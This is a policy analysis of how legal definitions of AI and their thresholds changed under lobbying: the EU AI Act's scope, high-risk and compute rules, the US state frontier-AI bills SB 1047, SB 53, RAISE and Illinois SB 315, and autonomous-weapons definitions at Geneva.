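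The guidelines also treat rule-based systems unevenly. They count early medical expert systems as AI because those systems reason from knowledge that doctors encoded. They list search methods among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that uses minimax, which searches ahead through possible moves. The French payment code is a simpler case because it applies fixed rules to a claimant's details.

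### Ordinary software and serious harm

Companies, like the governments, complained that the definition covered too much. Trincado Castán lists Intel, IBM and the industry association DigitalEurope among those who told the Commission so. According to *EU AI Act* (2023), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, industry shared the New York agency's worry about spreadsheets. Estimates of compliance costs ranged from about €5,000 to €400,000, though researchers dispute them, and the burden would be heaviest for small firms.

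A second argument for a narrow definition was that older software does not create the problem that justified a separate AI law, namely that machine learning can produce results its own developers cannot foresee or explain. Denmark also raised a constitutional objection to letting the Commission amend the annex, because the Commission could then change what the whole Act covered without a vote on a new law. The Council's text removed that power. Renda and Engler saw the power as an advantage because the Commission could bring a new technique under the Act quickly, whereas amending the law might take years.

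Critics of the narrower definition mainly objected that simple systems also do serious harm. Researchers have documented racial and gender bias in computer programs going back to the 1970s. If nobody explains a decision, a linear regression is as opaque to the person affected as a neural network. The French benefit debts support this objection, since no machine learning was involved. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, warned that a narrow definition would push companies away from machine learning and towards expert systems, although the EU wanted to encourage the use of AI.

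Renda and Engler also feared that developers would train a model and then rewrite it as step-by-step code to escape the law. The final text largely prevents this. It excludes systems whose rules only people have defined, but a machine would have found the rules in the rewritten code.

Renda and Engler answered the complaint about cost by saying that most AI systems would be subject to no duties anyway. The Commission expected fewer than 10 percent to fall into the high-risk category, where most of the obligations apply. That is a good answer for a spreadsheet maker, but it does not fully answer the argument about legal certainty, because a company still has to work out whether the Act covers its product. Narrowing the definition has not solved that problem either. The Commission needed 64 paragraphs to explain the narrower definition, and lawyers at Linklaters complained in Conventus Law's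 *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* that these left plenty of grey areas.

### The dispute moves to the high-risk category

Linklaters also doubted that the grey areas mattered much, since the most heavily regulated uses usually need technology that is clearly AI. By then the argument over scope had largely moved to those uses. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Duties for high-risk systems include risk management, checks on training data and human oversight.

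The Commission's proposal treated every system with a listed purpose as high-risk. According to the European Parliament, the Council's 2022 text added a "horizontal layer" to exclude systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. In 2023 Parliament added its own condition that a system must pose a "significant risk". The two institutions disagreed about the definition of AI, but both narrowed the high-risk category.

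The result is Article 6(3). A system on the Annex III list escapes the category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The article gives four situations in which this holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
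- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider judges whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons before selling the system. This gives companies considerable room, because they make the first decision about whether the duties apply to them. The article's one firm limit is that a system whose purpose is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate them.

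The Austrian score profiles people and affects their access to training, so the exemption could not apply to it. It is almost certainly high-risk if it counts as an AI system, but otherwise the Act imposes no duties on it. The definition matters a great deal here, contrary to the general view at Linklaters, because a simple technique serves one of the most sensitive purposes.

According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on the high-risk category classify a system by the purpose its provider intends, regardless of human involvement. An employment agency could not take its scoring system out of the category by having an adviser approve each result. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so it would be odd if meeting that requirement removed all the others. Under the Geneva text on weapons, by contrast, a system can fall out of scope if a human chooses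 the target.

The draft also addresses companies that divide a product into parts. Suppose one program extracts facts from job applications, another scores them and a third ranks the candidates. The provider might argue that the first does only preparatory work. Under the draft, the three count as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The drafters said they wanted to prevent circumvention.

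These interpretations keep the category fairly wide, but companies have more time before it affects them. Under a deal of 7 May 2026, the duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, with no change in scope.

### Why weapons are outside the Act

No version of the definition brought weapons under the Act, because a separate clause, Article 2(3), excluded military systems from the start. The 2021 proposal left out AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", which several governments considered too narrow an exclusion. Sweden argued that very few systems serve only defence or national security, and cited rulings by the EU's top court as a reason to write the exclusion out in full. Czechia wanted to replace "exclusively" with "predominantly" for security and defence, and gave the example of an air-defence system that could also be used against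 a natural object from space on a collision course.

Malta wanted the Act to cover military AI, with exemptions only after public consultation and an assessment of the effects on human rights. Estonia supported excluding military AI and suggested a recital explaining that lethal autonomous weapons were a matter for international law. The Slovenian compromise used similar reasoning without naming those weapons. Its recital called public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

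The final Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. Sweden and Denmark had asked for the exclusion to apply to any organisation, so that it would cover private contractors as well as the armed forces. But the final text kept the word "exclusively", so if a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army for its drones and to a police force for finding suspects, the army's use is out of scope and the police force's use can be in scope.

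The AI Act's military exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so it covers weapons regardless of how much AI they contain. It also leaves the regulation of autonomous weapons to international law, and so to the talks in Geneva.

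## How did the EU define general-purpose models, and who wants the compute threshold raised?

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose and had no rule for a model that could serve almost any purpose. The same language model might write advertising copy for one customer and rank job applicants for another. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law. For two years they disagreed about whether the developer of such a model should have duties too, or only the company that put it to a risky use.

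### The model or its use

The Slovenian compromise of November 2021 favoured developers, since selling a general-purpose system would not by itself have made anyone subject to the Act. The Council's position of December 2022 applied some of the duties for high-risk systems to developers but exempted those whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses. In June 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models", the large models on which other firms build products.

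Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates and criticises corporate lobbying, reported in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (February 2023) that Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on their customers. OpenAI made a similar argument in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which TIME magazine published the following June. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, although it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It also objected to a draft amendment that would have treated systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. Parliament's final position did not include that amendment.

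OpenAI's argument was consistent with the rest of the Act, which classified everything else by purpose. The main objection was that a firm renting access to a model cannot inspect its training data or fix its flaws, so a rule that binds only the customer puts the duty on the party least able to carry it out.

In a second report, *Byte by Byte* (November 2023), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. The meetings are good evidence that industry had access to the Commission but weaker evidence that it had influence, since Parliament voted for binding duties in mid-2023.

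The French, German and Italian governments came closer to removing those duties than the companies had. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, they circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish standard descriptions of their models and at first face no penalties for breaking the code. Like OpenAI, the three governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI. France and Germany each had a start-up that built large models, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and press reports at the time linked the two governments' position to those firms.

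The December 2023 deal set a short list of duties for every general-purpose model and reserved the more expensive ones for a "systemic risk" class. The three governments' idea survived in a weaker form. A developer can follow a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the duties themselves are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

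### From "significant generality" to 10^23

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to have "significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be able to form part of many different products. A developer cannot easily check a model against those words, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, approved in July 2025, added a compute threshold. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

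The Commission derived the compute threshold from a recital that treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on a large amount of data. The Commission's estimates of the training compute for eight models of roughly that size ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Parameter count and training compute can classify the same model differently. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the compute threshold, while another with 600 million was above it because its developer had trained it on eleven times as much text.

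The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its consultation that spring. It raised the threshold after deciding that several of its original examples did not represent the models the Act should cover, because they came from universities and research non-profits with no commercial purpose. The change narrowed the definition, but not in a way that helps large companies.

The compute threshold is only an indication, and a model's abilities can override it. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks.

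Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation required of other developers. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The exemption ends once a model enters the systemic-risk class, so entering that class adds more obligations for a company that gives its models away than for one that sells access.

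### The systemic-risk class

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, and the provider has to prove that it lacks them.

The compute count covers the main training run, later fine-tuning, and generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one. An estimate may be off by 30 percent, so a company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used slightly more than 10^25.

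A company planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP must estimate the figure before the run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. With the notification, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The useful evidence is benchmark results, or forecasts of them, showing that the model will fall well short of the best models. The Commission will not accept safety measures as an argument, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

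The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it agrees with the company, the model leaves the class on the day the company is told, and the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Before refusing, the Commission must give the company a chance to be heard, and it must give reasons for a refusal.

How much this route helps a company depends on the words "most advanced", which the Commission reads as a standard that rises as models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the strongest in 2023, and its developer would have had no case. A developer that used the same amount of compute in late 2026 could have a good one. The rebuttal can therefore partly substitute for a higher threshold, but it applies to only one model at a time, and the Commission will also weigh how far the model exceeds the threshold.

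The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users. A company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Adams and colleagues worry about developers who build just below a threshold, and this power partly addresses that concern because the Commission could still designate a model trained at 9 × 10^24.

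Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds, including the one for compute, "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission writes delegated acts alone, and Parliament or the Council can block but not rewrite them. The national governments had removed a similar power over the list of AI techniques, but they accepted this one. The Commission has a duty to act, but it decides when a change has become necessary, so a government that wants a new number has to persuade it.

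### When a modified model gets a new provider

The Act does not specify when a firm that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's test, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test does not apply to the original developer, because the Commission treats all of that developer's work after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

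Meta's Llama 3.1 shows how high this bar is. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For models of this type, the Commission accepts an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

- The original training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.
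- If a hospital group trains the model further on 10 billion tokens of medical text, it uses 6 × 405 billion × 10 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one five-hundredth of the limit.

The number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the test depends only on the number of tokens. The hospital group would become a provider only if it trained the model on more than 5.2 trillion tokens. Under the Commission's assumptions about chip speed and use, that would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month. The Commission concedes that few modifications now meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

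A firm that does cross the limit with a model like this one also takes on the systemic-risk duties, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The firm's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification.

If the firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For Llama 3.1, this would be about a quarter of the limit based on its actual training compute. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore makes the rule stricter for firms that adapt its models.

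### How many models are above 10^25

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It lists another 22 that it believes fall below that threshold but cannot rule out. The list runs to the middle of 2025 and counts each base model once, not each version, so the total in late 2026 must be higher. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

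These figures are rough because many developers don't publish their training compute, and where details are missing Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24, so the estimate wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission has better information because companies must send it their own estimates.

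Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends past trends in investment, chip performance and the number of models released each year. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These totals are much less certain than the upward trend. The paper concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold would have to supervise far more models every year or keep raising the threshold.

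### The campaign for a higher number

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. In 2023, the two governments had argued against binding rules for general-purpose models. After losing that argument, they tried to raise the threshold above their own companies' models, as the claim under test predicts.

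Epoch AI's list suggests who would benefit from a higher threshold. Mistral is the only developer on it from an EU country, and its two models used about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The list includes no German models. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would exclude both Mistral models and 12 of the other 23 for which Epoch AI gives a figure, including models from Nvidia, Huawei and ByteDance. At 10^26, the figure that California and New York use, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would still be covered.

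Raising the threshold would therefore help many American and Chinese firms as well as local ones. The largest developers would gain less, because they would escape duties on their older and smaller models but not on their newest. A company whose biggest model falls between the old and new thresholds would leave the systemic-risk class altogether, and Mistral was in that position in mid-2025.

Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, also backed revising the threshold and wanted the Commission to add a rebuttal mechanism. Bengio has no commercial model near the threshold, so self-interest does not explain his support. Such experts may want a higher number because officials who must supervise dozens of middling models have less time for the few that could do the most harm.

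Raising the threshold removes every model below it from the presumption without anyone examining what those models can do, whereas a rebuttal requires the company to show that its model is weak. Article 52(2) already lets companies contest the presumption, so the experts' request would add most if companies could learn in advance which evidence would succeed.

Heim and Koessler give improving algorithms as a reason to lower a compute threshold, which counts against the campaign to raise the EU's. How much it counts depends on what the class is for. The threshold should stay where it is or fall if the class is meant to cover models above some absolute level of danger, but it has to rise if the class is meant to cover only the leading models of the day. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which supports the second view, as does the Commission's reading of it. But the Act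 also lists algorithmic improvements among the developments that may require an update, and those are mostly a reason to lower the threshold.

The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief national governments on an update on 18 September 2025, and preferred to handle the matter separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note lowered the priority of criteria for systemic risk, although clearer criteria would help companies judge whether a rebuttal was worth attempting. By April the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, though experts and governments had asked for one.

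The compute threshold appears not to have changed before enforcement began. The amending law that postponed the high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, but it did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission's enforcement powers over those models began on 2 August. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and their recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A higher systemic-risk threshold would not have exempted those companies from these requests, because the duty to publish a summary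 applies to every general-purpose model.

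## How did the thresholds in US state AI safety bills change between first draft and final text?

The compute threshold in the US state bills stayed at 10^26 training operations from California's SB 1047 in February 2024 to the law Illinois adopted in July 2026. Legislators changed the other conditions, mostly by adding tests of how much a developer spends or earns.

The table applies each version to three imaginary developers:

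- The established company earns $5 billion a year. It spent $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- The start-up trained an identical model at the same cost but earns only $200 million a year.
- The distiller earns $1 billion a year. It trained three models on the outputs of the established company's model, a method called distillation. Each took 5 × 10^25 operations, cost $40 million and performs about as well as a typical model of 10^26 operations.

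"Light" means that only a law's basic duties apply.

| Version | Test | Established company | Start-up | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Over 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar benchmark performance | In | In | In |
| SB 1047, March 2024 | The same, with "in 2024" due for deletion | In | In | In |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | In | In | Out |
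| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | In | In | Out |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Developer has trained a model with over 10^26 operations | In | In | Out |
| SB 53, 16 July 2025 | The same, and revenue over $100 million | In | In | Out |
| SB 53, September 2025 (enacted) | Over 10^26 operations, with full duties only above $500 million in revenue | In | Light | Out |
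| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model | In | In | In |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 (final) | Same as the enacted SB 53 | In | Light | Out |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Same as the enacted SB 53 | In | Light | Out |

### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first draft, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to rule out hazardous capabilities before training a "covered model" or else adopt a long list of safeguards. The definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as well as any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the usual benchmarks, even if its training took less compute. According to the Senate Judiciary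 Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the words "in 2024" were a drafting leftover that Wiener agreed to delete.

The word "or" made this a wide definition. As training methods improved, the law would have covered models trained with less computing power, even if the threshold stayed the same. But developers would have faced uncertainty, because they cannot know a model's benchmark scores before training it. To limit the burden, the draft let a developer skip most duties if its model would score lower than one already known to be safe.

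In June, amendments to SB 1047 changed the "or" in its threshold to "and" and removed the performance test. The bill now covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this "The Big Flip". He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. At that price, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the law applied, and more as computing became cheaper.

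Neither definition covered any model that existed at the time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the required compute. The leading developers' models would soon meet both definitions, so the change made no difference to them. It helped later firms that could match a 10^26 model with less compute, such as the distiller. Mowshowitz thought the practical loss might be small, since those firms could already have used the exemption for models behind the leaders.

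The origin of the $100 million test is hard to trace. The California Chamber of Commerce and two industry groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Mowshowitz blamed industry lobbyists for the change but cited no letter asking for it. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, described the test as a way to exclude small companies' models, and the Assembly committee used it to reassure start-ups. A year later, in comments on SB 53, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies advised against reviving the test because cost was a poor measure of risk. The test therefore looks like a concession by the bill's backers to worries about start-ups, and there is no public evidence that large developers asked for it.

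The committee's June amendments also made the bill stricter by removing the exemption for models that trailed the leading ones and requiring outside audits from 2028. The text that passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required the audits from 2026 instead.

The committee also wanted to let a state agency revise the compute figures from 2027, lowering them if training methods improved or raising them to avoid wasting time on harmless models. However, the agency could not change the $100 million test. If it had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, most models between the old and new thresholds would still have been excluded because they cost too little.

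### The fine-tuning floor

Another amendment dealt with developers who fine-tune someone else's model. The June text treated the result as a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that, the original developer stayed responsible for the altered copy.

The committee doubted this was workable. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous with a tiny fraction of the compute that would make them responsible for it.

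In August Wiener added a condition that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this would protect open-source developers. No agency could change the amount.

At 2024 prices, the new $10 million floor excluded nobody who met the compute threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $21 million, more than twice the floor. The floor would matter only if computing became much cheaper or the agency lowered the compute figure, so it worked as a guarantee that the law would not later extend to cheaper modifications. It benefited people who modify models but did little for the laboratories that train the originals, because they kept their duties for most altered copies.

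### A veto for covering too little

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, reproduces much of his veto message. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

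The objection about smaller models was that the bill covered too little. The first draft would have partly met this objection, because small models with similar general performance were in scope until June. The amendment meant to calm fears about start-ups made the bill easier to criticise for covering too little. Trade groups had made the same argument about small models during the debate, and the veto gave them the outcome they wanted by preventing any law.

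Newsom then appointed a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025. The group thought compute thresholds worked best as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues had proposed. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to change the numbers and even the metric itself.

### SB 53 and the revenue test

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, required developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but did not require specific safeguards. The version of 8 July 2025 applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027 the attorney general could revise that definition, but only to cover "well-resourced large developers at the frontier".

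On 16 July the Assembly committee added a requirement that the developer earn more than $100 million a year, so that the law would not burden start-ups. The figure came from a transparency proposal published nine days earlier by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is a company the bill would regulate.

The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the working group's finding that compute alone is an imperfect measure. However, the working group had advised against general tests of a developer's size. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that a small firm can build an influential and possibly risky model. It also warned that such tests could cover huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoids the second problem because it does not cover a bank with billions in revenue unless the bank trains a model using more than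 10^26 operations.

The July amendments also widened the bill. They counted fine-tuning and other later training towards the 10^26 total, so a developer could cross the threshold after the main run. The committee lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" from more than 100 to more than 50.

The next major revision came on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing six days later, listed several ways in which the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Three of them affected scope:

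- The revenue figure for the full duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- A developer's smaller models dropped out. Before, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations also had to include its other foundation models in its safety protocol or explain why it left them out.
- The attorney general lost the power to revise the definition. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes each year from 2027, and the legislature will decide.

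The higher revenue threshold did not help the established company, and the start-up moved from full duties to light ones. The July version completely exempted a firm with $50 million in revenue and a 10^26 model, but the September version requires it to publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The September version also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large group cannot escape the full duties by placing its models in a small subsidiary.

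The analysis does not name whoever asked for $500 million. The main trade groups had not, at least in their published letters.

### What the trade groups asked for

In July and again in September, the California Chamber of Commerce and other technology associations argued that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They repeated the example of DeepSeek and complained that the bill excluded small developers whose models could cause catastrophic harm.

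Taken literally, this request by regulated parties for a wider definition would count against the claim that they push thresholds upward. But in the July letter they also asked for a bill that would "not capture all big foundational models". A test based on risk would have extended the law to some small firms and exempted some models made by large ones. It would also have been much harder to write, since the state would have had to decide how to measure risk before it could say who was covered. The associations may have believed their argument about DeepSeek, but accepting it would probably have delayed the law.

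The Chamber of Progress objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" in SB 53. That bill had no such threshold, but SB 1047 did, so the group may have carried over its objection from the earlier bill. In September the other associations wrote that the bill applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. They overlooked the new light duties for smaller developers. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

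The associations had more success opposing the attorney general's power to change the threshold. Their July letter objected to giving an official "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was subject to the law, and the September text removed that power. It is unclear whether this narrowed the law's scope, because the attorney general could have raised the threshold as well as lowered it, and could not have added small developers without new legislation. Without that power, the numbers stay fixed until legislators vote to change them.

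The associations also got most of what they wanted on the definition of catastrophic risk. The July bill included models that "assist in a cyberattack", and the associations complained that ordinary software can do that too. In the September text, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step no longer qualifies under that heading. The associations also asked lawmakers to exclude publicly available information, federal operations and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The September text excludes all three, but it keeps extortion and theft by deception, which the associations had wanted to remove.

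These changes to the risk definition leave the same companies in scope but reduce what they must assess and report.

The public record does not show which companies were behind the associations' letters. In their July letter, the associations included a section on "competing viewpoints in industry" and urged legislators not to give anyone a competitive advantage, which suggests that their members disagreed.

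### The laboratory that supported the bill

Anthropic is the only leading AI developer on the Assembly committee's list of supporters and opponents. In September it wrote that SB 53 would "govern powerful AI systems built by frontier AI developers like Anthropic". Its support is strong evidence against the claim, because Epoch AI estimates that one of the company's models, Claude Opus 4, was already above the threshold.

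Anthropic also gave reasons that served its own interests. It said the bill would add little burden because it would formalise practices that Anthropic and other large laboratories already followed. It argued that, without a law to create "a level playing field", competition could push companies to weaken their safety programmes. It praised the exemptions for smaller companies and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

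A company in Anthropic's position gains little from a narrower scope, because any rule for the largest developers will cover it. It gains more from light obligations that also apply to its rivals. This fits a weaker version of the claim, in which only companies near a threshold try to move it, while companies far above it focus on what the law requires of them. SB 1047 offers some support for this version, since every draft covered the large laboratories and most of the August amendments dealt with liability, enforcement and testing.

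### New York drops cost and distillation

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two texts.

The original act defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from a frontier model, however little compute that took. To count as a "large developer", a company had to spend more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The $5 million test mattered only for distilled models, because every other frontier model already cost over $100 million.

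The distiller in the table meets these conditions. It spent $40 million on each model and $120 million altogether, but stayed far below 10^26 operations. The amended act no longer covers it because the amendments removed the clause on distillation.

Lawmakers also removed the $100 million cost test from the definition of a frontier model, which widened the law. If the established company later trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for only $60 million because chips have become cheaper, the amended act counts it as a frontier model, which the original would not have done.

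One drawback of replacing the spending threshold with a revenue threshold is that it can exempt a developer from the act's full duties just as its models become powerful. An AI company can spend heavily for years before it earns much revenue. The original act would have imposed full duties on a company that raised $2 billion from investors and spent $200 million training a model, even if it had hardly any customers. Under the amended act, the same company has only light duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

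Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as narrowing who counts as a large developer, and says that matching California's law may make compliance easier for companies operating in both states. Hochul's conditions for signing are the only documented request for the amendments. Large developers had an interest in a single set of definitions, but neither law firm reports that any company asked for these definitions.

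New York's amended act no longer requires the largest developers to undergo annual outside audits, and it no longer bans them from releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also has no special protection for whistleblowers, and its maximum fines are a tenth of what they were, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and pay towards the regulator's costs. A new office in the state's financial regulator can demand further reports.

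New York exempts universities engaged in academic research, but California does not. The exemption seems to have little practical effect for now, since few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

### Illinois copies the definition and adds audits

Illinois adopted the combination of compute and revenue thresholds that California and New York had settled on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that SB 315 applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The start-up would again have light duties, and the distiller would have none.

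The Illinois bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Most companies had little to gain from disputing its scope, since those covered in Illinois already had to comply with the same definition in California.

Illinois imposes heavier duties, however, requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies these audits as the main difference from the other two laws. They begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had also included audits. SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but the September amendments removed that requirement.

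## Do governments and AI companies narrow definitions in the same way?

Governments and AI companies have both argued for definitions that exclude their own systems, mostly when those systems were near the boundary of a proposed definition. Parties that almost any rule would cover have tended to dispute the obligations instead, as the United States did in Geneva and the largest AI laboratories seem to have done in California. The public texts usually show whether a party argued for a broader or narrower definition, but seldom its reasons.

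### Why definitions might be strategic

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published the primer *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) as the expert group was starting its work. The institute predicted that supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons would each look for a definition that served their aims, and that the discussion would be "driven by political and strategic motivations". It suspected that some states avoided broad definitions for fear of covering weapons they already had, or soon would have, and raising doubts about their legality.

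UNIDIR's remedy was to describe the whole category first, then identify the applications that cause concern, and only then decide what to do about them. A navy could then agree that its missile-defence gun was autonomous without admitting that anything was wrong with it. But a government that accepts the broad description has to trust later negotiators not to apply the strictest rules to everything it covers, and a government that expects a ban has little reason to trust them.

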